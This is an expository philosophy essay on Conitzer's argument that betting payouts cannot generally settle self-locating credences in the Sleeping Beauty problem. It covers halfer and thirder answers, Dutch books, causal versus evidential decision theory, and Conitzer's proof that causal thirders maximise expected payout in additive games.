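# Conitzer on whether rational choice can settle self-locating beliefs

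## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the attempt to settle it with bets

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, asks whether philosophers can settle the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe on waking without knowing the day, by looking at which beliefs lead to good decisions. He argues that they generally cannot, because a plainly mistaken belief can lead to a good payout. But in games where each choice adds a separate amount to the total, and given a standard theory of choice, one of the two rival answers always leads to the best expected payout and the other sometimes does not. Conitzer counts this in favour of the first answer but does not think it settles the matter.

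The *de se* beliefs in Conitzer's title, also called self-locating beliefs, are about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, illustrates them with John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens finds a biography of himself and learns a great deal about Rudolf Lingens from it, but he is still lost because he does not know that he is Lingens.

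### Two answers, two methods

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought the puzzle to philosophers' attention. In the version now standard, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but the awakenings are indistinguishable to her, so she can't tell which day it is. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) should she have in Heads?

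One argument leads to 1/2. Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday because the coin is fair. She already knew that she would wake at least once, so waking rules out neither outcome and gives her no reason to change her credence. The rival argument leads to 1/3. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, there will be about 500 awakenings after Heads and about 1,000 after Tails. Only about a third of all awakenings therefore follow Heads, and Beauty cannot tell which kind she is in.

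Elga argued for 1/3 without appealing to long runs or betting. When Beauty wakes, it may be Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails, or Tuesday after Tails. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two Tails situations deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should consider Heads and Tails equally likely, because the coin is fair and the researchers could wait until that night to toss it. The two Monday situations therefore also deserve equal credence, which makes all three equal, at 1/3 each. David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should keep her credence in Heads at 1/2 and give each Tails situation 1/4. He accepted the awkward consequence that, on learning it is Monday, she must raise her credence in Heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Other defenders of 1/2, the "double halfers",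 hold that her credence should stay at 1/2 even then.

"Halfer" and "thirder" are names for methods, and the fractions are only what the methods yield in this one case. A halfer asks which outcomes her evidence leaves open and otherwise keeps their original probabilities. A thirder weights the probability of each outcome by the number of awakenings it brings. In the notation of Briggs, slightly simplified, if P(W) is the ordinary probability of a possible course of events W, and N(W) is the number of awakenings in W that Beauty might now be in, then

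thirder's credence in W = P(W) × N(W), divided by the sum of the same product over all possible courses of events.

If the coin were biased to land Heads two times in three, the halfer's credence in Heads would be 2/3. The thirder's would be 1/2, because Tails would be half as likely as Heads but would lead to twice as many awakenings.

### How a bet is supposed to test a belief

Someone with a credence of 1/2 in a proposition should be willing to bet on it if a win returns at least twice the stake, and someone with a credence of 1/3 should be willing if it returns at least three times the stake. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, say this link is broadly accepted when other things are equal (for instance, when the bettor does not mind risk and values each extra pound as much as the last). The link allows arguments from bets back to beliefs. A Dutch book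 is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. If a credence leads someone to accept a Dutch book, the argument goes, something is wrong with the credence, because she would lose money whatever the facts were.

The bettor must know the terms, or her loss shows only that she was tricked. This condition is easy to violate in Beauty's case. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against the thirder that consists of two bets. She gains 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails from a bet on Sunday, then loses 20 on Heads and gains 10 on Tails from a bet on Monday. But if the bookie offers the second bet only on Monday, a Beauty who knows this can tell from the offer that it is Monday, and she will refuse. If he also offers it on Tuesday, she gains 10 twice on Tails and ends up 5 ahead. Christopher Hitchcock, who spotted the flaw, proposed that the bookie sleep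 and wake under the same protocol as Beauty. The bookie then knows no more than she does and must offer the same bet at every awakening.

Hitchcock used this arrangement in 2004 for a Dutch book against the halfer. On Sunday the bookie offers an even-money bet on Tails for 15. At each awakening he offers an even-money bet on Heads for 10.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
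| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer has a credence of 1/2 in Heads on Sunday and again whenever she wakes, so she considers each of these bets fair. Because she is indifferent to a fair bet, the bookie adds a few pennies to each one so that she prefers to take it. She still loses about 5 whichever way the coin falls. A thirder takes the Sunday bet but turns down the later ones, because she calculates the value of each as 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, an expected loss of about 3.33.

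The halfer loses money on average even without the Sunday bet. If she accepts the Heads bet at every awakening, her *ex ante* expected payout (her average total payout, computed before the experiment begins) is 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, compared with 0 if she refuses it every time. The Sunday bet has an average payout of zero, so adding it only turns her average loss into a certain one.

### What Beauty takes her choice to affect

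All this assumes that a halfer, on waking, weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 10. Whether she does depends on her theory of rational choice. She judges an act by what it causes if she follows causal decision theory (CDT), and by what it is evidence for if she follows evidential decision theory (EDT). The two theories usually recommend the same act, but they differ in Beauty's case because her choice at one awakening is strong evidence of what she does at another, even though it has no influence on it.

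For the causal halfer, accepting the bet wins her 10 if the coin landed Heads and loses her 10 if it landed Tails, and it doesn't change what she did or will do on the other day. If she is sure that she accepts on the other day, accepting now has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5, and refusing now has an expected value of 1/2 × 0 − 1/2 × 10 = −5. If she is sure that she refuses on the other day, both options have an expected value of 0. Any loss from the other day is the same whether she accepts or refuses now, so the bookie's extra pennies break the tie and she accepts.

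An evidential halfer reasons from the fact that her awakenings are indistinguishable. Briggs argues that Beauty has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding on both days, so she can be certain of betting alike on both. If she accepts now and the coin landed Tails, she accepts twice and loses 20. At even credence, she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20 and gets −5, so she refuses the bet and Hitchcock's Dutch book fails after Sunday. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that an evidential decision theorist would calculate this way, and Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, used this observation against Hitchcock, as Conitzer (2015) recounts in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

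So a halfer can escape by giving up CDT. She can also keep CDT and deny that the loss counts against her, as Schwarz (2008) does in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He compares her to a player in a game with her own clone. Each has a box, and a coin toss has put either 60 dollars in both boxes or nothing in either. The player keeps what she finds, but pays 40 if she opens an empty box and another 40 if her clone does. Whatever the clone does, opening is worth 10 more to her on average than not opening. Yet if both open, she can expect to lose 10, and if neither does, she loses nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The causal decision theorist opens her box, and Schwarz thinks she is right to, because she controls only her own choice. Beauty's two Tails awakenings are related in the same way as the player and her clone. On this view, she should take the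 bet and accept the loss, which is no evidence that her credence of 1/2 was wrong. This will persuade only those who already think the causal reasoner acts well in the clone game; anyone who thinks she acts foolishly will take Beauty's loss as another reason to drop CDT.

### Counting the awakenings once

Briggs worked out the general pattern behind these cases. Beauty can account for the two awakenings on Tails in her credence, as a thirder does, or in the stakes, as an evidential decision theorist does. She can do both, either or neither, and the table shows what each of these four combinations yields for Hitchcock's awakening bet. The last column gives the amount the bet would have to pay on Heads for Beauty to find it fair, if it loses 10 at each Tails awakening.

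| Beauty's position | Credence in Heads | Loss she counts on Tails | Value of accepting | Fair win on Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | 20 | −5 | 20 |
| Thirder with CDT | 1/3 | 10 | −3.33 | 20 |
| Thirder with EDT | 1/3 | 20 | −10 | 40 |

Judged from Sunday, the bet breaks even when it pays 20 on Heads, because Beauty loses 10 twice on Tails. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both get this figure because they count the second awakening once. A causal halfer doesn't count it, which is what Hitchcock's Dutch book exploits. An evidential thirder counts it twice, and Briggs built a matching Dutch book against her. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. At each awakening she takes another that loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. She considers the awakening bet fair because she counts both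 Tails wins, for a total of 10, and 1/3 × 20 equals 2/3 × 10. Like the causal halfer, she loses 5 overall however the coin lands.

The two sound combinations also agree on other bets of this kind. Let X(W) be what a bet pays at each awakening in W. An evidential halfer expects to collect X(W) N(W) times, once per awakening, so she accepts when the sum of P(W) × N(W) × X(W) over all W is positive. The causal thirder counts X(W) only once but multiplies it by her credence in W, which is already weighted by N(W). Her sum is therefore the evidential halfer's sum divided by a positive number that does not depend on her choice, so the two sums have the same sign. In the standard problem that number is 3/2, which is why she gets −3.33 where the evidential halfer gets −5. Briggs proved that anyone who bets by this rule is immune to Dutch books.

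Bets alone therefore cannot distinguish a causal thirder from an evidential halfer. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Briggs also reached this conclusion by measuring the accuracy of the credences directly, without bets. The proof about bets assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer later dropped that assumption and found a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

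The choice between CDT and EDT might even affect which rule Beauty should use to update her beliefs, though so far only a side question suggests this. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends halfing as the update with the best expected accuracy for someone about to lose her memory, but grants that her evidence on waking supports 1/3. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, he asks what she should believe on Wednesday, when the experiment is over, and says the answer might depend on which theory one uses to assess the update. He gets 1/2 from EDT and thinks by analogy that CDT plausibly gives 1/2 too.

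### Whether fair odds reveal a credence

Bradley and Leitgeb object to an earlier step in Hitchcock's argument. They agree that Beauty must bet as if her credence in Heads were 1/3, but deny that this means her credence should be 1/3. Suppose a bookie offers you a bet on Heads after a fair toss. If the coin landedHeads, someone has swapped all the money for perfect forgeries, though neither of you knows this. You should not bet, since you can lose real money but win only forgeries, yet your credence in Heads should still be 1/2.

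A second example is closer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If the coin lands Tails, you get two real offers of an even-money bet on Heads, in succession. If it lands Heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you do not know. Any given offer falls into one of four cases, each with a probability of 1/4. You lose the stake in two of them, win it in one, and in the other nothing happens because the bet is imaginary. With a stake of 10, accepting loses 2.50 on average, so you should decline even though your credence in Heads is still 1/2. According to Bradley and Leitgeb, betting odds and credences differ whenever the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome being bet on and the bettor cannot tell how large the bet is or whether it is real. Replacing the hallucination with dreamless sleep and adding amnesia turns this example into the Sleeping Beauty problem.

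That last substitution matters because the victim of the hallucination cannot rule out the imaginary offer, whereas Beauty, being awake, knows that she is not sleeping through Tuesday. A thirder can say that this is Beauty's extra information, since ruling out one of four equally likely cases leaves Heads with a probability of 1/3. The halfer will answer that Beauty never expected to find herself in the fourth case and so has nothing to rule out. But then her whole credence of 1/2 in Heads applies to a real bet, and by causal reasoning that bet is worth 0 to her, not less. Bradley and Leitgeb get a negative figure by adding the Tuesday bet to the Monday bet, as the evidential halfer already does. Their examples do show that betting odds can differ from credences, but they give a causal halfer no reason of her own to refuse the bet.

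Draper and Pust found the objection unconvincing, but they still thought there were serious reasons to worry about Hitchcock's argument, and they offered a new Dutch book for 1/3 meant to avoid them. As Conitzer describes it, someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before she makes the second bet. Lewis's halfer then has a credence of 2/3 in Heads, up from 1/2 on Sunday. A bookie can therefore buy a ticket from her on Sunday for 30 that pays 60 on Heads, and sell it back to her on Monday for 40. She is certain to lose 10. Following EDT doesn't prevent the loss, because the Monday bet is offered exactly once however the coin lands. Double halfers avoid it because their credence in Heads stays at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday.

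## Why a high payout does not show that a belief is correct

Hitchcock's bets count against halfers who follow CDT. Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, devised a richer game in which thirders instead choose badly and halfers choose well. Conitzer starts from this game and argues that it provides little evidence for or against either answer, because Beauty can choose badly for reasons unrelated to her credences.

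### Shaw's Waking Game

Researchers toss a fair coin. They wake Beauty once, on Monday, if it lands Heads, and four times, from Monday to Thursday, if it lands Tails. Each time, she presses one of two buttons, Left or Right. She knows the rules, but she can't take notes or tell the awakenings apart. She doesn't learn how the coin landed until the game is over, when she receives a single payout.

| Coin | What Beauty pressed | Payout |
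|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | $400 |
| Heads | Right | $200 |
| Tails | Left on all four days | $100 |
| Tails | Right on all four days | $200 |
| Tails | Left on Monday, Right at least once later | $200 |
| Tails | Right on Monday, Left at least once later | $100 |

Shaw forbids Beauty to randomise. He also supposes that she has watched many other people go through similar experiments and is convinced that a person makes the same choice at every awakening. Conitzer needs only the weaker assumption that Beauty is certain she makes the same choice on all her *other* awakenings, which he calls Consistency in Other Rounds. She can still ask, as a causal decision theorist will, what would happen if she chose differently this time.

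A thirder gives each of the five possible awakenings a credence of 1/5. That makes 1/5 for Heads, 1/5 for Monday after Tails and 3/5 for a later day after Tails. If she presses Left on all her other awakenings, her expected payouts are

Left now: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 100 = 160

Right now: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 100 + 3/5 × 200 = 180.

If she presses Right on all her other awakenings, they are

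Left now: 1/5 × 400 + 1/5 × 200 + 3/5 × 100 = 180

Right now: 1/5 × 200 + 1/5 × 200 + 3/5 × 200 = 200.

Right is better by 20 dollars in both cases, so she presses Right. She has the same information every time she wakes, so she presses it every time and earns 200 dollars. If she had always pressed Left, she would have earned 400 after Heads and 100 after Tails, an average of 250.

A causal halfer avoids this. Her credence is 1/2 that the coin landed Heads, 1/8 that it is Monday after Tails, and 3/8 that it is a later day after Tails. If she presses Left on other days, she values pressing Left now at 250 and Right at 187.50. If she presses Right on other days, she values Left at 262.50 and Right at 200. She therefore presses Left every time and gets the better average. Switching to EDT does not help the thirder, as Shaw also showed. The thirder would still choose Right, because by her credences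 pressing Left throughout is worth 1/5 × 400 + 4/5 × 100 = 160, while pressing Right throughout is worth 200.

Shaw argues that standard decision theory fails in special cases like the Waking Game, and that the rational choice sometimes does not depend on one's credences about where one is in time. In this game, anyone can work out on Sunday that Left is the better policy, using only the payoffs and the fairness of the coin. Shaw therefore does not conclude that Beauty should be a halfer. He doubts a large class of strategies for finding out how she should update her self-locating beliefs, and he questions whether finding out is important.

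The thirder goes wrong by counting the same 100 dollars at each of her three later awakenings after Tails. Pressing Right costs her 200 dollars if the coin landed Heads and gains her 100 if this is a later day after Tails. There are three such days, so she gives the gain three times the weight of the loss. But if she switches from Left to Right on all four days, her total payout after Tails rises by only 100, from 100 to 200.

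The halfer also miscalculates, giving the gain of 100 a weight of 3/8 when, from Sunday's point of view, the weight should be 1/2. This error is harmless with Shaw's numbers, but a small change to the rules makes it costly. Suppose that pressing Right after Heads pays 320 instead of 200. Always pressing Right then averages 260, while always pressing Left still averages 250. The causal halfer weighs a loss of 80 at 1/2 against a gain of 100 at 3/8, finds Right worse by 2.50, and keeps pressing Left. The thirder presses Right and does better. If payouts showed which credence was correct, the correct answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem would depend on whether pressing Right after Heads paid 200 or 320.

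### A bad result without a doubtful belief

Conitzer removes the coin to separate the payout from the credences altogether. In his game Three Awakenings, Beauty always wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Each day she again presses Left or Right, without memory of the other days, and her payout depends only on how many times she presses Right.

| Presses of Right | Payout |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
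| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose Beauty accepts Consistency in Other Rounds. Pressing Right today raises her payout from 200 to 300 if she presses Left on both other days, and from 0 to 100 if she presses Right on both. Either way she gains 100, so a causal decision theorist presses Right. She does this on all three days and ends up with 100, when pressing Left each day would have earned her 200.

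Her beliefs are not at fault. Halfers and thirders agree that she should give each day a credence of 1/3, and even these credences make no difference, because the rules treat the three days alike. The only relevant thing she doesn't know is what she does on the other two days.

Conitzer describes this as a coordination problem between Beauty's past, present and future selves. If she could remember, she would press Right once and Left twice and collect 300. Without memory, she cannot make one day different from the others. Her three selves share a single payout, so their interests do not conflict as those of the player and her clone do in Schwarz's game, where each keeps her own winnings. Beauty's selves fail because the value of each press depends on the other two.

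The game needs three awakenings so that Beauty's reasoning can miss a loss. As the number of times she presses Right goes from zero to three, the payout changes by +100, then −300, then +100. She considers the first change when she imagines pressing Left on the other days, and the last when she imagines pressing Right on them. She never considers the middle one, because it matters only if she presses Left on one of the other days and Right on the other, which Consistency in Other Rounds rules out. With only two awakenings, she would consider both changes, and if each were a gain, pressing Right throughout would be a gain too.

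Three Awakenings involves no chance, so it also avoids a doubt about the Waking Game. The choice in Three Awakenings is between 200 for certain and 100 for certain. In the Waking Game, always pressing Left pays more on average, but it may pay only 100, whereas always pressing Right guarantees 200. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, argues that writers on Sleeping Beauty are wrong to assume that maximising expected winnings is rational. A coin toss might increase your wealth by 50% on Heads and reduce it by 40% on Tails. You gain 5% on average, but one win and one loss leave you with only 90% of what you started with, and if you keep staking everything, you can expect to lose nearly all of it. Abramowitz therefore judges a bet by how fast wealth grows when the bettor repeats it many times, which amounts to comparing geometric means. Left's possible payouts, 400 and 100, have a geometric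 mean of exactly 200, the same as Right's guaranteed payout. By that standard, a Beauty with no other money has no reason to prefer Left to Right, but one with any savings at all should prefer Left.

### When a false belief pays better

Beauty has so far done badly with correct beliefs, and Conitzer next shows that she can do better with a plainly false one. He adds a coin that lands Heads 99% of the time. After Heads, Beauty plays Three Awakenings as before. After Tails, she also wakes three times, but gets 100 dollars for each press of Left and nothing for Right. She wakes three times in both cases and never learns anything about the coin, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in Heads should be 99%.

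With that credence, and assuming Consistency in Other Rounds, she expects that if she presses Right, she will gain 100 dollars with probability 0.99 and lose 100 dollars with probability 0.01. She presses Right every time, and her average payout is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 dollars.

Now suppose that she mistakenly reverses the coin's odds and is 99% confident of Tails. She thinks she is almost certainly in the simple game that rewards Left, so she presses Left every time. Her average payout in the actual game is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = 201 dollars. She would press Left with any credence in Heads below 1/2. To earn more than 99 dollars by this reasoning, she has to be wrong about the coin by at least 49 percentage points.

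A false belief can pay off by luck. Conitzer's example is a gambler who thinks that red comes up two times in three at roulette, therefore bets on red once, and wins. The win does not show that the belief is correct. Averaged over all the ways the wheel might stop, though, the bet loses money, so anyone who judged the belief by its *ex ante* expected payout would be right to rate it poorly.

Beauty passes that stricter test with the inverted credence and fails it with the correct one. With the inverted credence, she would keep earning more if the researchers repeated the experiment a thousand times. She also earns more however the coin lands, since choosing Left throughout pays 200 rather than 100 after Heads and 300 rather than 0 after Tails. She is lucky in that her mistake kept her from reasoning her way to Right.

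### Whether causal decision theory is to blame

Both of Conitzer's games depend on what Beauty believes about her other awakenings, but she need not be certain that she acts the same way on all of them. In Three Awakenings, pressing Right loses 300 if there is a split, meaning that she has pressed or will press Right on exactly one of the other days, and otherwise gains 100. Right is therefore better as long as she thinks a split is less than 25% likely. She seems to have little reason to think it more likely than that if she has the same information each day and cannot randomise. If she can randomise, a split becomes a real possibility and the analysis changes, as in the work of Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) on games with imperfect recall.

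The argument also depends on CDT. An evidential decision theorist presses Left, because pressing Left every time gives her 200 and pressing Right every time gives her 100. In the version with the coin, her correct credence of 99% gives 201 for Left and 99 for Right, so she again presses Left and gets the best result available without randomising. A reader might therefore conclude that Conitzer has found a fault in CDT rather than a reason to distrust payouts.

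Schwarz (2008) discusses a similar difficulty in *The Absentminded Driver*, but his solution doesn't obviously help a causal decision theorist also reach Left in Three Awakenings. A driver has to take the second exit off a highway to get home, but she can't tell the exits apart or remember whether she has passed one. If she expects to turn off at any exit she reaches, this must be the first, so she should drive on. If she expects to drive on at any exit, she should turn off. She has to predict her choice before she can make it, which Schwarz calls "a coordination problem of some sort". He suggests that she should not treat the choice she is trying to predict as causally independent of what she does now, because it is the choice she makes at any exit, including this one. In Three Awakenings, however, Beauty holds fixed what she does on the *other* two days, and her press today has no effect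 on that. She also doesn't face the driver's circular problem, since Right is better whichever way she predicts.

Conitzer thinks CDT is prominent enough for his example to make us cautious about using rational choice to find the correct credences. He accepts that the example may also help the case for EDT. Readers can avoid some of his conclusions by giving up CDT, and he says that persuading them to do so might be an even more significant effect of the example, but he is "not willing to go that far" himself.

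Conitzer doesn't need CDT to be true, so it doesn't matter that a theory's prominence is little reason to believe it. Anyone who attributes Beauty's loss of 100 dollars to CDT already accepts that her credences were not at fault. A payout depends on both a belief and a theory of choice, so a low payout doesn't show which one is at fault. The same difficulty arises in the driver's problem, where Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, finds that combining halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT gives four different solutions.

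Adopting EDT would not make payouts a safe guide either. Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists works even though Beauty's credences are again hard to dispute. In it, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she can buy a bet for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy another for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's colour.

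Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room next, Monday with a black room next, or Tuesday after a black room. These are equally likely, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. A causal decision theorist values the second bet at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24 for it. But the black room is like the white one in every relevant respect, so an evidential decision theorist takes buying the bet in the white room as evidence that she also buys it in the black room. If the coin came up "opposite", she expects to gain 9 twice. If it came up "grey", she loses 24 once. Her expected total is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. Combined with the Sunday bet, her purchases lose her 2 however the coins land.

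A false belief would again have served her better. If she had ignored the colour of the room and kept her credence in "opposite" at 1/2, she would have valued the second bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refused it. She would then have held only the Sunday bet, which gains 1 on average.

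## Additive games, in which thirding maximises the payout

Beauty does badly in Three Awakenings because the value of each press depends on what she presses on the other days. Conitzer next considers games without this dependence, which he calls additive. He proves that a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest possible *ex ante* expected payout in every additive game, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. He needs a general proof because, even if one game favours thirders, another might favour halfers, as Shaw's Waking Game does.

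### What makes a game additive

In an additive game, the coin alone determines how many times Beauty wakes and what she knows each time. Each action adds an amount to her payout that does not depend on what she does at other awakenings.

To put the condition on payouts in symbols, let W be a possible result of the coin toss, after which Beauty wakes n times. Let π(W; a₁, …, aₙ) be her payout if she takes action a₁ at the first awakening, a₂ at the second, and so on. Then for every awakening i and any two lists of actions, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ,

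π(W; a₁, …, aᵢ, …, aₙ) − π(W; a₁, …, bᵢ, …, aₙ) = π(W; b₁, …, aᵢ, …, bₙ) − π(W; b₁, …, bᵢ, …, bₙ).

Each side of the equation is Beauty's gain from taking aᵢ instead of bᵢ at awakening i. Her other actions come from list a on the left and list b on the right, and the gain must be the same in both cases.

Three Awakenings fails this test because pressing Right can gain 100 or lose 300. The Waking Game also fails. After Tails, pressing Right on Tuesday raises the payout from 100 to 200 if Beauty presses Left on the other three days, but gains nothing if she presses Left on Monday and Right on Wednesday. Hitchcock's bets pass, since each wins or loses the same amount whatever she does about the others.

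The condition on later awakenings matters because an action might otherwise benefit Beauty by giving her information to use later. Conitzer points out that such indirect gains might not be additive even when the direct payments are, and that someone could perhaps use them to reconstruct Three Awakenings.

When both conditions hold, the payout splits into separate pieces. Choose a default action for each awakening, and let g(v, a) be the change in payout when Beauty replaces the default at awakening v with action a. This change is the same whatever else she does, so she can replace the defaults one at a time and add up the changes:

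payout after W = c(W) + the sum of g(v, a) over all awakenings v that follow W.

Here c(W) is what the defaults alone would pay. Beauty cannot influence it, so she can ignore it.

### Why the thirder gets the most

The proof treats each information set separately. In the standard problem, all three possible awakenings belong to a single information set, but Conitzer also allows games in which Beauty sometimes wakes in different surroundings.

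Suppose she wakes in information set I, and let N(I, W) be the number of awakenings in I that follow W. A thirder's credence in W is proportional to P(W) × N(I, W). She divides it equally among those N(I, W) awakenings, so the number cancels out. Her credence in a particular awakening v is therefore

P(W(v)) / D,

where W(v) is the coin result that leads to v, and D is the sum of P(W) × N(I, W) over all results. In the standard problem D is 3/2, so each awakening gets (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3.

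Because she follows CDT, she treats her actions at other awakenings as fixed. They add the same amount to her payout whatever she does now, so she simply picks the action a with the highest value of

(1/D) × the sum of P(W(v)) × g(v, a) over all awakenings v in I.

From Sunday's point of view, awakening v contributes P(W(v)) × g(v, a) to the average payout, because it happens only if the coin gives W(v). An information set contributes the sum of these terms over its awakenings. This sum is D times the quantity that Beauty maximises on waking, and D is a positive number that she cannot change, so her choice also maximises the set's contribution. The same is true of every other information set, so her choices together maximise the average payout. She does not need Consistency in Other Rounds, or any other view about what she does on other days.

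To show that a halfer can do worse, Conitzer uses the standard problem with two buttons. If the coin landed Heads, Left pays 3 and Right pays nothing. If it landed Tails, Right pays 2 at each awakening and Left pays nothing.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer, on waking | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Causal thirder, on waking | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 |
| *Ex ante* average of always pressing it | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |

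The halfer presses Left and averages 1.5, while the thirder presses Right and averages 2. The halfer chooses Left because she gives the two Tails awakenings together no more weight than the single Heads awakening. How she divides her credence between Monday and Tuesday makes no difference, because Right pays 2 on both days. She would make the same mistake if Left paid any amount between 2 and 4.

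Seeing a slip of coloured paper could lead a halfer to the better choice. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a second fair coin determines whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, then on the usual reading of halfing she rules out only Heads with blue paper on Monday. Three equally likely combinations remain, two of them with Tails, so her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. She then presses Right and averages 2, although the paper has nothing to do with the first coin. Briggs counts this instability against halfing. Conitzer reports John Pittard's suggestion that halfers look for a reading that keeps the credence at 1/2, but with that credence Beauty would go back to pressing Left.

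The converse also holds. A causal decision theorist is sure to maximise her *ex ante* average payout in every additive game only if she has the thirder's credences. Suppose Beauty follows CDT but has different credences. Then she must overrate some awakening relative to another in the same information set. For example, she might think v is twice as likely as w, when a thirder thinks they are equally likely. If she is offered 2 for pressing Left at v, 3 for pressing Right at w, and nothing otherwise, she presses Left, though Right has the higher *ex ante* average. Similar payouts exist for any such discrepancy. Even a Beauty with a credence of 1/3 in Heads would do worse in some games if she thought Monday likelier than Tuesday after Tails.

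### Which Dutch books a causal thirder escapes

Conitzer derives a result about Dutch books from his proof. A causal thirder is safe from them if the bets meet three conditions:

- Beauty learns at the start which bets the bookie will offer at which awakenings, and she does not forget this.
- Her betting affects neither her later awakenings nor the outcome of any other bet.
- The bookie offers the same bet at any two awakenings that she cannot tell apart.

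Such bets form an additive game, with Sunday's bet as an extra first round. A causal thirder achieves the best possible average, which is at least 0 because Beauty could refuse every bet and end up with 0. She therefore won't accept a Dutch book, since that would bring her average below 0. The last condition rules out the flawed Dutch book against the thirder, in which the second bet was available only on Monday, so Beauty could infer the day from the offer.

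Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, nevertheless constructs a Dutch book against them in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. If Conitzer's proof is right, these bets must violate at least one of its conditions. Korzukhin blames CDT for letting an agent's decision depend on the value of outcomes she knows are impossible. This diagnosis also fits Three Awakenings, where Beauty presses Right partly to get a 300-dollar payout, though she could work out that she will press the same button every day and never receive it.

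Korzukhin argues that the new Dutch book, together with Briggs's against evidential thirders, gives a purely decision-theoretic argument for halfing. But halfers also face Dutch books, from Hitchcock if they follow CDT and from Conitzer if they follow EDT. Those bets, like Briggs's, meet all three conditions. Of the four combinations of halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT, only thirding with CDT avoids a loss as long as the conditions hold.

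CDT can also lose money for reasons unrelated to Beauty's amnesia. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a Dutch book against CDT as part of the debate over Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs accordingly. Additive games have no such predictor, since the coin's probabilities don't depend on what Beauty is inclined to do.

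### Why evidential decision theory does not rescue the halfer

An evidential halfer plays the two-button game correctly. She counts both Tails payments, values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2, and presses it. An evidential thirder also presses Right, but she would still press it if Left paid 5. She would then value Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, even though Left would average 2.5 and Right only 2.

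So far this is Briggs's pairing of halfing with EDT, but Conitzer shows that the pairing fails in some additive games. In his counterexample, Beauty wakes in one or both of two rooms, depending on the toss of a fair three-sided coin.

| Coin | Where Beauty wakes | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Room 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tails | Room 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Edge | Room 1 and Room 2, one after the other | 0 | 2 each time |

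Always pressing Left averages 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always pressing Right averages 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. If Beauty wakes in Room 1, she can rule out Tails, so she has a credence of 1/2 each in Heads and Edge. The rooms are alike in every way that matters, so if she follows EDT, she takes pressing Right here as strong evidence that she also presses it in Room 2. She values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, so she presses Right. She does the same in Room 2 and averages only 4/3.

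Thirders have the same credences here, so halfing is not the problem. Some versions of halfing give different credences, but Conitzer can make them match by adding an awakening after both Heads and Tails, in a third room where Beauty has no decision to make.

Switching from Left to Right in both rooms loses 3 after either Heads or Tails and gains 4 after Edge. Her mistake in Room 1 is that, having ruled out Tails, she no longer counts the loss after Tails but still counts the whole gain of 4.

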